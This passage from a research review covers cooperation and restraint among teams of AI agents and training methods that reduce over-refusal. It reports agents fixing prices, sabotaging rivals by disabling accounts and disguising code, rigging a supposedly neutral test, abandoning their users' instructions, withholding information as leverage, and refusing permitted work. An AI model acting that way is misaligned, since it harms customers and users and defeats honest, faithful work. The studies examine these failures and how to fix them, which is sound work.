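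That split is rough, because it depends on the order in which the analysis adds the behaviours. The model that read the transcripts also had information about how each program had performed, which could have influenced its judgements. It did have to support them with quotations. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The programmers had clear roles, but no role included the safety of the whole program. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work uninvited can also cause harm. Training may contribute to this habit by rewarding agents for following instructions closely. But copies of the same models intervened more often when they worked alone, so the division of work also mattered.

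### Appeals to harmony

Agents may also speak up about a problem without confronting whoever is causing it. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, looked for this in a story about ten people in a residential facility who face growing sexual coercion and punishment for resisting. The title refers to harm caused by a treatment, in this case a prompt telling agents to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui varied how many of the ten agents received the prompt but did not change their training, so the results concern instructions rather than post-training.

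The main measure is a "collective pathology" index based on counts of keywords and text markers. It rises when more remarks contain private thoughts or sexual content, and falls when more contain protective language. In English, the index fell from 1.27 when no agent had the prompt to −1.22 when all ten had it. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to 1.00.

A larger experiment covered 16 languages. When every agent had the prompt, the index fell in eight languages, with the largest drops in English, Russian and Turkish. It rose in the other eight, most in Dutch, Italian and French, but the average trend in that group was indistinguishable from zero. In tests with three models, the improvement in English recurred, while the reversal in Japanese depended on the model.

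Fukui argues that the prompt made Japanese-speaking agents more protective, but that they expressed this through appeals to group harmony, such as "let's support each other", that did not challenge the person causing harm. About 89% of protective remarks in Japanese took this form, compared with 41% in English. But the Japanese share was the same with and without the prompt, so the prompt may have produced more of these appeals but did not make agents favour them over other kinds of protection.

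It is also doubtful that the prompt left the Japanese-speaking groups worse off. When the story's authority figure tried to impose silence, 74% of agents refused with the prompt, compared with 52% without it. Across the 16 languages, the difference between the two groups came entirely from markers of private thought, such as text in brackets, and not from sexual or protective content. A second index, meant to capture a gap between words and actions, rose in 15 languages, but it counts protective remarks as a sign of the problem, so it can rise because agents follow the prompt.

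The events also followed a fixed script, so no objection could have stopped the coercion. To find out whether appeals to harmony harm a group, a tester would need a version of the story in which confronting the culprit can change what happens.

### What a named decision-maker can repair

Putting someone in charge helps most when nobody is responsible for a problem. In the sepsis project, Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. On average, the share of cases caught was 26 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team. A written safety specification from the manager raised the share by 15 points, and the two measures together raised it by 32.

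The specification seems to have made each part of the program more cautious, but it hardly changed how often agents tested the program or fixed problems. Only the combination reliably made teams perform as well as a single agent on the sepsis task, and it worked almost as well on the recommender. These programs caught more cases by treating more patients, so they also cost more to run. The researchers tested only Claude models.

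Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole program did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having programmers review each other's work. When eight agents share a duty, each can still expect another to act. Making one agent responsible removes that expectation, but the agent also needs authority that the others will respect. The crew short of air chose people by lottery, but the choice failed because nobody enforced it.

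A leader also helped with the computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues added an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. The group's score rose by 13 to 57 percentage points across all team sizes, even when the leader could only give advice. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. The leader was also warned against splitting the budget evenly, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone, so better instructions may explain some of the gain.

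The merge queue shows that appointing a leader is not enough. In the hardest scenario, four code changes were waiting, and there was time to test and merge only three.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team without a leader | 65% | 55% |
| Leader without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Leader, with everyone told the order of priority | 45% | 67% |
| Same, and the leader drops the last change at once | 95% | 96% |
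| No leader, with everyone told the order of priority | 97% | 67% |

The last three rows rest on about five runs each, so small differences mean little. But a leader without guidance made results worse, and leaders did well only when their first message ruled out the lowest-priority change. Opus 5's agents did just as well without a leader once they knew the order. Someone had to decide what to leave out, and an unguided leader did not reliably do so.

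A leader can't make up for missing information either. Letting only a designated leader place group orders worked no better than rerunning the same team, but making the agent read its messages before ordering helped a lot. In the fork-sharing task, a rule about which side to reach for first removed the deadlock without a leader.

Appointing a leader may also be hard when agents work for different people. A company can put one of its own agents in charge of a project, but when strangers' agents meet on a shared service, there may be nobody with the right to choose one. The service's operator can still build in a rule that works without a leader, such as the check for unread messages.

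## Agents that give too little

Groups of agents also lose when their members keep what others need, and such cases are at least as easy to find as over-sacrifice. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could give any number to a fund, which grew by 60% and paid out equally to its members. If all seven share one fund, each token given adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total but returns only 0.23 to the giver.

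Each round, agents also chose between two funds, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone gave everything and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody gave or punished. Both figures include an allowance for rewards and punishments.

| Model | Share of tokens given | Decisions to give a quarter or less | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
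| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 55% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 46% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 46% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 27% | 69% | 39.8 |

The o1 and o3 reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, gave less than the conventional models. But the two kinds of model also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not be the cause. The three effort settings of o3-mini allow a closer comparison, and its agents gave more as they reasoned more. At high effort they were also erratic, giving at least three quarters of their tokens in 66% of decisions and almost nothing in many others. That result comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview.

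Punishment can cost a group more tokens than it brings in. Each punishment takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. Contributions to the fund earned each o3-mini agent at high effort about 7.5 tokens a round, but punishments must have cost it more than 10, since it ended below 40. GPT-4o's agents never punished, and they earned more than Llama's although they contributed less.

The prompt set no goal, so agents had to choose their own. In groups where giving collapsed, agents cited the chance to free-ride to justify 28% of their contribution decisions, compared with 0.1% in groups that kept cooperating. The agents' stated reasons match their behavior, though such reasons may not be what drives a model's choices.

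### Help withheld at no cost

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had nothing to gain from free-riding. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. An agent could see who had each piece, ask for it, and send copies of its own pieces at no loss to itself. The prompt told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system. Agents that asked for everything they needed, sent whatever others asked for and submitted finished tasks immediately would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

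The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from lack of skill. The table shows the share of those 204 tasks that were completed.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
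| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Copies of o3 performed almost perfectly when they could count on an answer, so they knew how to do the work. They failed when they had to choose to send information themselves. In 39% of the private notes they wrote before acting, they planned to withhold information or use it as leverage. In one note, a copy called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such plans in their notes. Bargaining made little sense in this setting because senders still had the information after sharing it and lost nothing.

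The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Its copies answered 95% of requests when they handled every step themselves, but they completed far fewer tasks when software made the requests automatically. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed them, as simple unwillingness to share would not explain the drop.

A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. This suggests that o3's agents were paying attention to their own earnings even though the prompt told them to maximise everyone's. Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared readily, did slightly worse with the bonus. Spelling out the best policy in the prompt raised o3's output by 83%. Despite the study's title, more capable models were not clearly less cooperative. The correlation between capability and output was only 0.16 across the eight models tested, which are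 too few to rule out a link in either direction.

### High stakes and visible payoffs

The stakes in these experiments were low. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios with higher stakes, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Two copies of the same model play each scenario as a game, without talking. Across 15 models, the pair reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases.

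| Game | Scenarios | Best outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% |

Selfishness can't account for all the failures. Nearly 60% came from the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, and chicken, where each wants the other to give way but both suffer badly if neither does. Most of the rest came from stag hunts, where players may simply distrust each other, and the battle of the sexes, where they want to choose the same option but disagree about which.

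Models differed most in the prisoner's dilemma, where Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When the researchers gave only the payoffs, models defected in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. The stories mention harm to people outside the game, which the payoffs leave out, so some models may have cooperated for their sake. But exact numbers don't make every model selfish, since the copies in the disaster game also knew the payoffs and still overpaid.

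Cobben and colleagues then told six models that an institution was in place to help the players. A trusted mediator who privately advised each player raised the share of best outcomes by 31 points, from 62%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points, partly because they backfired in chicken. A player who was told that the other would give way often went straight ahead, which is the best response to someone who will yield. But both players had received the same assurance. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with contracts, and to 26% when players could only exchange promises.

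### Price-fixing and sabotage

Agents that pursue their own goals competently can also harm people outside their group. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no way to talk, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion by themselves, because competition also pushes sellers with equal costs towards the same price. Stronger evidence would be a price that stayed well above cost.

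Sellers who fix prices show restraint towards one another, since each gives up the chance to undercut the rest, but this harms their customers. If an item costs the seller 10 and a customer values it at 13, she buys it at a price of 11, and the two of them gain 3 in total. At 15 she doesn't buy it, and that gain is lost. Whether the sellers hold back too much or give too little depends on whether the customers count as part of the group. Claude models running shops have given customers too little and, in Project Vend, too much.

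The agents that Anthropic ordered to rewrite one program in three languages did more obvious damage. They soon took each other for saboteurs. Some disabled the others' accounts, ran scripts that kept killing rival processes, or disguised their code as another agent's. Anthropic ran 120 of these contests with each model. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of theirs, while most contests between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended.

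Even the more capable models often locked their rivals out before making peace. In several contests, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to settle the conflict by testing which programming language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When Rust won, the losing agents dropped their own users' instructions. This ended the fight, but it may not have been what those users wanted.

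Agents can also take too much without any hostility. When a group shared a job queue with limited capacity, its members flooded it with automatic requests, each trying to get its own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### Different models under the same rules

In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) placed 225 copies of a model in nine city blocks with room for 50 residents each. Residents are most satisfied when their block is half full, and they prefer a slightly crowded block to a slightly empty one. If a resident moves from a block of 30 to a block of 20, their satisfaction score falls from 0.90 to 0.84, but the total for the two blocks rises by 1.32 because everyone else is better off. The prompt asked agents to consider both their own satisfaction and the total.

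Copies of o1-mini and o3-mini settled at 86% of the best possible total, and almost none of their moves raised the total without benefiting the mover. Copies of Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 reached the best total, and more than half of their moves were selfless in this way. The published percentages could come from as few as 13 moves by Gemini's copies and 27 by DeepSeek's, so the exact shares are unreliable. But all four are reasoning models, released in 2024 and 2025, so reasoning doesn't always make a model selfish.

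A public message board raised the result for o1-mini from 86% to 93%. Its most popular message urged residents to keep the neighbourhoods balanced by staying where they were. The board barely changed the result for o3-mini.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, found a sharper contrast between models. They put two copies of a model next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Either copy could share its energy, or kill the other and take its energy. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared in 83%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, neither attacked nor shared.

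GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% when one added sentence told agents that they were players in a simulation game. The percentages suggest about six trials per condition. If so, attacks fell from five to one, which could be chance (*p* = 0.08).

Sharing did not make the pair better off in this test. An agent that stands still uses one unit of energy a turn, so 40 units provide about 40 turns of survival in total, whether the two agents split them or one takes them all. The test therefore measures willingness to give or take, but not whether giving helps.

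GPT-4o's results also show how hard it is to call a model generous or selfish in general. It gave 69% of its tokens in the public goods game and cooperated in 79% of the prisoner's dilemmas set by Cobben and colleagues, but it usually attacked here.

### Agents told to put their user first

Real agents often work for someone who wants an advantage. Willis and colleagues had models write programs to play social dilemmas, some for users who put the group first and some for users who wanted to exploit it. In the first version of the study (February 2026), they report that when users put individual gain first, newer models tended to produce worse results for the group than older ones. In the public goods game, groups of exploitative programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 earned the lowest possible total, while those written by DeepSeek-R1 did well.

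Some older models may have done better only because they ignored the instruction. Mistral 7B wrote nearly the same programs for both kinds of user. It is also a small model without reasoning, so its age may not explain the result. A later version of the study covers only three recent models and does not repeat the claim. The conflicts at Anthropic are evidence against it, since Mythos 5 made peace far more often than the older Claude models.

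The recent models follow the user's stated goal closely. In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's programs cooperated 68% of the time for group-minded users and 8% for selfish ones.

Willis and colleagues also simulated users who copy whichever models and instructions earn the most. In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over, and the groups achieved between 4% and 23% of the best possible result, depending on the game. Groups of four achieved between 57% and 91%. A few small groups made up entirely of cooperators can do well enough for others to copy them, but this rarely happens in large groups.

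### Whether both failures have the same cause

Agents might give too much in some settings and too little in others because they follow habits regardless of the consequences. An agent that always gives an even share wastes money when there is little risk of disaster, and gives too little in a public goods game, where the group does best if everyone gives everything. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the first mistake in the disaster game, where it paid an even share at every level of risk. In the public goods game, o3-mini's agents made the second at low and medium effort, giving about half of their tokens round after round. But neither model has made both mistakes in a matched test.

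Unchanging behaviour can also have causes other than habit. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the growth of the fund from 20% to 150%, and Llama-3.3-70B gave about 94% of its tokens every time. An agent that wanted the highest total for the group would give everything at any of these rates. A selfish agent in a fund with at least three members would always give nothing, unless it feared punishment. Llama's steady giving is therefore as consistent with concern for the group as with habit. Copies of o1-mini gave 20% at the lowest rate, 27% at the usual one and 7% at the highest. The results for the changed rates come from single runs, but they show no sign that o1-mini gave more when gifts did more good.

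The fund with a threshold, which needs only half the group to give, is more informative. Willis and colleagues found that the programs for group-minded users gave too often if everyone used them. In a four-player version, averaged over all the situations the programs could face, GPT-5.4 Mini's gave 91% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5's 79% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's 70%.

Some of that extra giving is sensible. If four players can't agree on who gives, and each gives with the same probability, the group's expected total is highest at about 77%, because an empty fund lowers the total much more than an unneeded gift does. In a group of 64, the best rate is only a little over 60%, so the same extra giving becomes wasteful. The programs for selfish users gave between 19% and 24% of the time, which would usually leave the fund short. The same model can therefore give too much or too little, depending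 on the user's instruction. Its programs still responded somewhat to consequences, since many were more likely to give when others held back, as this game requires.

Much of the evidence on giving too little does not fit the idea that it shares a cause with giving too much. Agents that fixed prices or defected in a prisoner's dilemma chose what benefited them most. The players that went straight ahead in chicken responded correctly to what they knew about the other player, and o3 began to share when sharing benefited it. All of these agents tracked consequences, but mainly the consequences for themselves. An agent that contributes when there is no risk of disaster has the opposite problem, because its contribution benefits nobody. Teaching it to work out what its contribution achieves might stop the waste, but the same training could make a selfish agent better at exploiting its group.

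## Training restraint that fits the situation

An agent that takes everyone's losses into account still needs a rule for when to hold back. Suppose an action brings a benefit *B* if it is harmless and does harm *H* if it is not, and *p* is the probability of harm. Acting is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH* on average, and holding back is worth nothing, so the agent should act only while

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*)

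With *B* = 1 and *H* = 9, the limit is 10%. The earlier scoring example follows the same rule with *H* = 20. If a reward penalises harm but gives no credit for benefit, *B* is zero and so is the limit. The model then scores best by refusing any request that has any chance of being harmful. Almost every request has some chance, so the model learns to refuse almost everything.

In a team, *B* and *H* depend on what the other agents would do if this one held back:

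| Situation | *B* | *H* | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can do the task | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Five colleagues also lose 1 each if nobody does it | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| A later check stops four harmful actions in five | 1 | 1.8 | 36% |
| A careful colleague would do 90% of harmless tasks and 10% of harmful ones | 0.1 | 8.1 | 1.2% |
| A careless colleague would do 90% of both | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |

Having a careful colleague is a good reason to decline a doubtful task, because refusing loses little and the colleague will probably catch any harm. But if the colleague is a copy that would refuse the same tasks, the benefit of acting is still 1 and the limit stays at 10%.

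### Grading the answer as well as the decision

The rule so far allows only a full answer or a refusal, but an agent can often do part of what someone asks. Suppose a general answer without operational detail brings 0.6 of the benefit and a tenth of the harm. This partial answer is better than refusing when *p* is below 40%, and a full answer is better still only when *p* is below about 5%. Adding the partial option makes the agent safer when *p* is between 5% and 10%, where it would otherwise have answered in full, and more helpful between 10% and 40%, where it would otherwise have refused.

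OpenAI uses safe-completion training to teach models to look for this middle course. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's earlier models learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. One of them, o3, gave detailed figures for setting off a firework charge remotely when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same figures when the question was slightly blunter.

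The new training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI attaches a safety policy to each prompt and has a reasoning model choose between a full answer, general guidance, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A judge model discards unsafe answers. The model being trained then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. One grader scores how well the answer keeps to the policy (*s*) and another how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

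*r* = *h* × *s*

A response can be helpful by doing the task, offering useful alternatives or giving clear reasons. Suppose the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. A dangerous full answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets a reward of 0. General guidance that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6, while a bare refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 gets 0.1. If the reward were the safety score alone, the guidance and the refusal would both get 1, and training would not favor the guidance.

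On this formula alone, though, a severe violation scores hardly worse than a useless refusal. If a model's only alternative is a bare refusal, a full answer scores higher on average even with an 80% chance that the grader rejects it (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, against 0.1). If the model can give the general guidance instead, a full answer scores higher on average only when the chance of rejection is below one third. The formula therefore discourages risky answers only when the model has a good safe answer available.

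Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completions made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same otherwise. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and unclear requests and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

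The small gains on harmless requests are more relevant to over-refusal than that last gain, which has little bearing on it because refusing a malicious request is usually right. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a reply with safety advice 2, so a model can gain a point by refusing more informatively.

Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy compared the old and new versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, up from 87% for the old one. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, but the new one scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

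A team of agents may gain less from partial answers than a single user does. When asked about the firework charge, GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, withheld the figures and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. A person can use that checklist, but an agent waiting for a number can't continue without it. OR-Bench would count such a reply as an indirect refusal. Yuan and colleagues graded single replies, so their results don't show whether partial answers keep a chain of agents moving.

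*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in post-training from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method does not change which requests a model refuses, so it can make refusals more useful but is not meant to reduce needless ones.

### Putting a cost on refusing

A developer can also state in writing that refusing has downsides. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says an unhelpful answer is not automatically safe and treats excessive caution as a real risk alongside harm. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, and do others even if most senders have bad intentions.

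Under the threshold rule, declining when only one in a million senders means badly makes sense if the harm is about a million times the benefit, while agreeing when most do makes sense if the harm is smaller than the benefit. The constitution also says that other safeguards exist. These lower *H*, as the later check in the table does. A few prohibitions are absolute and apply whatever the benefit.

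These principles fit the rule well, but writing them down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. In the BLINDSPOT tests by Asif and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 still refused 17% of permitted work. An agent in a team also needs to know who depends on its work before it can judge how much harm a refusal would do, and a prompt about a single step may not include that information.

### Telling harmless requests from harmful ones

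Even with the right values for *B* and *H*, an agent will refuse harmless work if it overestimates *p*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces this mistake to how refusals spread during training. When a model learns to refuse one prompt, it also becomes more likely to refuse others that it processes in a similar way. The researchers measured how strongly training on one prompt would affect the answer to another, and found that the effect between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes was strong throughout safety training.

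Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, found related evidence inside three models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to separate harmful from ordinary prompts, and the classifiers labelled most harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones as harmful. They also give the example of a defence that cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B to 5.5%, but the defended model refused 76% of harmless prompts.

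Lu and colleagues add a stage called contrastive refinement before safety training. They give the model 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 500 harmful prompts, and adjust it to move its activations for the two groups apart at a middle layer. The adjustment is stronger for pairs that are hard to separate, and the later layers stay fixed. They then run ordinary safety training with 20,000 everyday examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts.

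The table compares this with ordinary safety training, both alone and with the harmless lookalikes added to its examples. It shows the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that each model answered and the share of harmful prompts from other tests that it handled safely.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answered, ordinary training | 72% | 34% | 59% |
| Harmless answered, lookalikes added | 69% | 53% | 59% |
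| Harmless answered, contrastive refinement | 83% | 71% | 85% |
| Harmful handled safely, ordinary training | 72% | 95% | 93% |
| Harmful handled safely, contrastive refinement | 81% | 94% | 91% |

Adding the lookalikes to the ordinary examples helped only one of the three models, so most of the gain seems to come from how the method uses the lookalikes. The refined models lost one or two points on a broad knowledge test, and Llama-3-8B lost six on a smaller science test. For the two larger models, a judge model chose the ordinarily trained version's answers slightly more often than the refined version's.

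Lu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, a method that overcounted refusals in the security study by Campbell and colleagues. All three models are small, and the test covers single prompts without tools. An agent often has to judge a request from a long history in which the harmful detail appears much earlier. Being better at telling harmful single prompts from harmless ones may not help with that.

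Some needless refusals can be prevented without training. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs a model with and without the title as an instruction, which is meant to bring out refusals, and compares the likely next words. If the most likely word with the instruction is also the most likely without it, by a clear margin, the method makes refusal more likely. Otherwise, it makes refusal less likely.

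Averaged over three models and three test sets, refusals of harmless prompts fell from about 30% to 19%, while refusals of malicious ones stayed above 99%. The method needs access to the probabilities of the model's next words, which companies don't always provide. It also needs extra computation at the start of each answer.

### Rewards that depend on the partner

Refusal training teaches an agent which tasks to accept, but not how much to give to other agents. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) addresses this by fine-tuning a small Gemma model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards for moral conduct. One reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. Another penalized the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

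Agents learn different kinds of restraint from these rewards. In the earlier game, each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and its partner nothing. Cooperating raises the players' total from 10 to 12 against a cooperator and from 4 to 10 against a defector. An agent rewarded for the total should therefore cooperate every time, even if its partner takes 10 each round and leaves it with nothing. Under the penalty, the agent is free to stop cooperating once its partner defects.

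The researchers report that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes that such training can help when developers and users choose to deploy it. A user who wants an advantage over others may well prefer a model without this training.

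Advantage alignment makes an agent's response to its partner part of the learning rule. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche et al., 2025) adapts it to language models. A move's advantage for a player is how much better it turns out than that player would expect on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens moves with a high advantage for the agent itself. Advantage alignment adds a bonus or penalty, calculated by multiplying the agent's advantage so far by the current move's advantage for the partner. If the agent is 2 points ahead of expectations and a move gives the partner 3 more than expected, the move gets a bonus of 6. If the agent is 2 points behind, the same move gets a penalty of 6.

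The agent therefore learns to be generous when the exchange has gone well and to hold back when it hasn't. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning taught models to exploit their partners. Models trained with advantage alignment reached higher group totals, and greedy agents could not easily exploit them. When others come to count on an agent's help, advantage alignment works better than rewarding the group's total, because a partner that takes without giving soon gets less.

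### When a contract cannot cover everything

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can't always rely on contracts to make selfish agents cooperate. Suppose two firms' agents build a program together. Each gets 5 if both work hard and 3 if both coast. If only one works hard, that agent gets 1 and the other gets 6. A contract can require both to take part, but it can't reward hard work if nobody can measure effort. Two selfish agents then coast and get 6 in total instead of 10.

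Now suppose that each agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total. If its partner works hard, working hard is worth 5 + 10λ to the agent and coasting is worth 6 + 7λ, so the agent works hard when λ is above one third. If its partner coasts, working hard is worth 1 + 7λ and coasting is worth 3 + 6λ, so the agent works hard only when λ is above 2. When λ is between one third and 2, the pair can settle on the best outcome, where both work hard, but they can also get stuck with both coasting.

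Huang and colleagues prove that selfish agents must lose some welfare if every available contract leaves the best outcome unstable in some situations. This follows almost directly from the assumption, so the result's importance depends on how often real contracts are that limited. They acknowledge that the result fails if a contract can cover everything that matters. They also exclude the congestion games in which concern for others did harm, because no action in those games is cooperative regardless of what others do.

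To test the argument, they had five models play games in which effort was hidden. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave a third set neither goal. The table shows how much of the best possible result the agents achieved, averaged over the models.

| | Own payoff | No stated goal | Group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | 0% | 9% | 100% |
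| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced contract | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced contract | 39% | 87% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, no contract | 15% | 28% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced contract | 17% | 94% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, enforced contract | 32% | 82% | 98% |

Selfish agents with contracts still fell far short of the best result, as the theory predicts. Agents without a stated goal came fairly close to it with a contract, even an unenforced one. Most of their improvement came from talking about an agreement, and concern for the group added perhaps 5 to 15 points. When contracts could cover every relevant action, the gap between selfish groups with enforced contracts and group-minded groups fell to 16 points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.36).

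These experiments used prompts to make agents care about the group, so they show what such agents achieve but not how to train them. They also suggest that current models are seldom too generous by default in games like these. Without contracts or a stated goal, four of the five models played as if λ were close to zero, and only GPT-4o showed clear concern for its partner.

### Choosing by group results

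A developer who tries many prompts and selects the best ones also shapes how much agents give. Huynh and colleagues mention work in which cooperation collapsed when prompts were selected for individual success but survived when selection was between groups. To see why, suppose two groups of four each play with the fund that doubles its contributions, and one group has three givers while the other has one. The keeper in the first group ends up richest, with 2.5 units, so copying the best individual spreads keeping. But copying the best group spreads giving, because the first group earns 7 units in total and the second earns 5.

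Selection between groups can also discourage waste. In the fund that needs only two givers, each giver beyond the second lowers the group's total, so a developer who ranks groups by their totals would drop groups with too many givers as well as those with too few. Like training on a group reward, this requires enough trials for the effect of unneeded gifts to show up in the results.

Competition between groups does not always preserve cooperation, even when the groups are small. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, competition between groups of four partly preserved cooperation in the public goods game and the shared fishery, but not in a collective-risk game.

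### Partners the agent has not met

Deployed agents will often meet models their developers never tested them with. The results for safe completions, contrastive refinement and the training-free method involve no other agents. Some evidence for advantage alignment comes from matches against greedy opponents. Huang and colleagues also mixed selfish and group-minded agents in a shared fishery, and report that a single defector could make a group collapse while earning more than the others.

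Training one agent might also change how other agents behave. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between teams, one agent trained to cooperate spread cooperation to untrained agents just by talking with them. That would make training useful well beyond the agents that receive it, but a persuasive agent could presumably spread a wasteful habit in the same way.

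Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, simulated a simplified New York where 150 agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 others tried to talk them into routes past advertising billboards. All were copies of the small model Qwen3-4B, and none could see which side another agent was on. After each round, the researchers labelled whole journeys as desirable or undesirable and trained the travellers on those labels. They also trained the advertisers, so the travellers kept facing new tactics.

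| | Before training | Eighth version | Tenth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 46.0% | 44.7% | 57.3% |
| Passed a billboard | 76.0% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| Did not follow a friendly tip | 88.2% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Did not follow a billboard tip | 93.5% | 93.9% | 92.7% |

Sinha and colleagues call the third row over-refusal. It fell while resistance to hostile tips stayed above 90%. Before training, the travellers followed 12% of friendly tips and 7% of hostile ones. In the tenth version, they followed 16% and 7%, so they had become slightly better at telling the two apart. But a traveller may have good reason to ignore a friendly tip that leads away from its destination, so ignoring one is not the same as refusing harmless work.

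The improvement in journeys completed is also uncertain. If we treat the 150 travellers as independent, the rise from 46.0% to 57.3% is borderline statistically significant (*p* = 0.05), and the tenth version is the best of nine. The experiment did not compare the training method with another, and a larger model wrote some of the training examples, so the method itself may not have caused the improvement.

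The travellers usually resisted each hostile suggestion, but 85% of those that rejected their first one later followed another. Contact with one advertiser led 57% of travellers past a billboard, and contact with several led 95%. An agent's restraint towards strangers therefore has to last through a whole conversation, and a test of single replies would have missed most of these failures.

### How much extra restraint to keep

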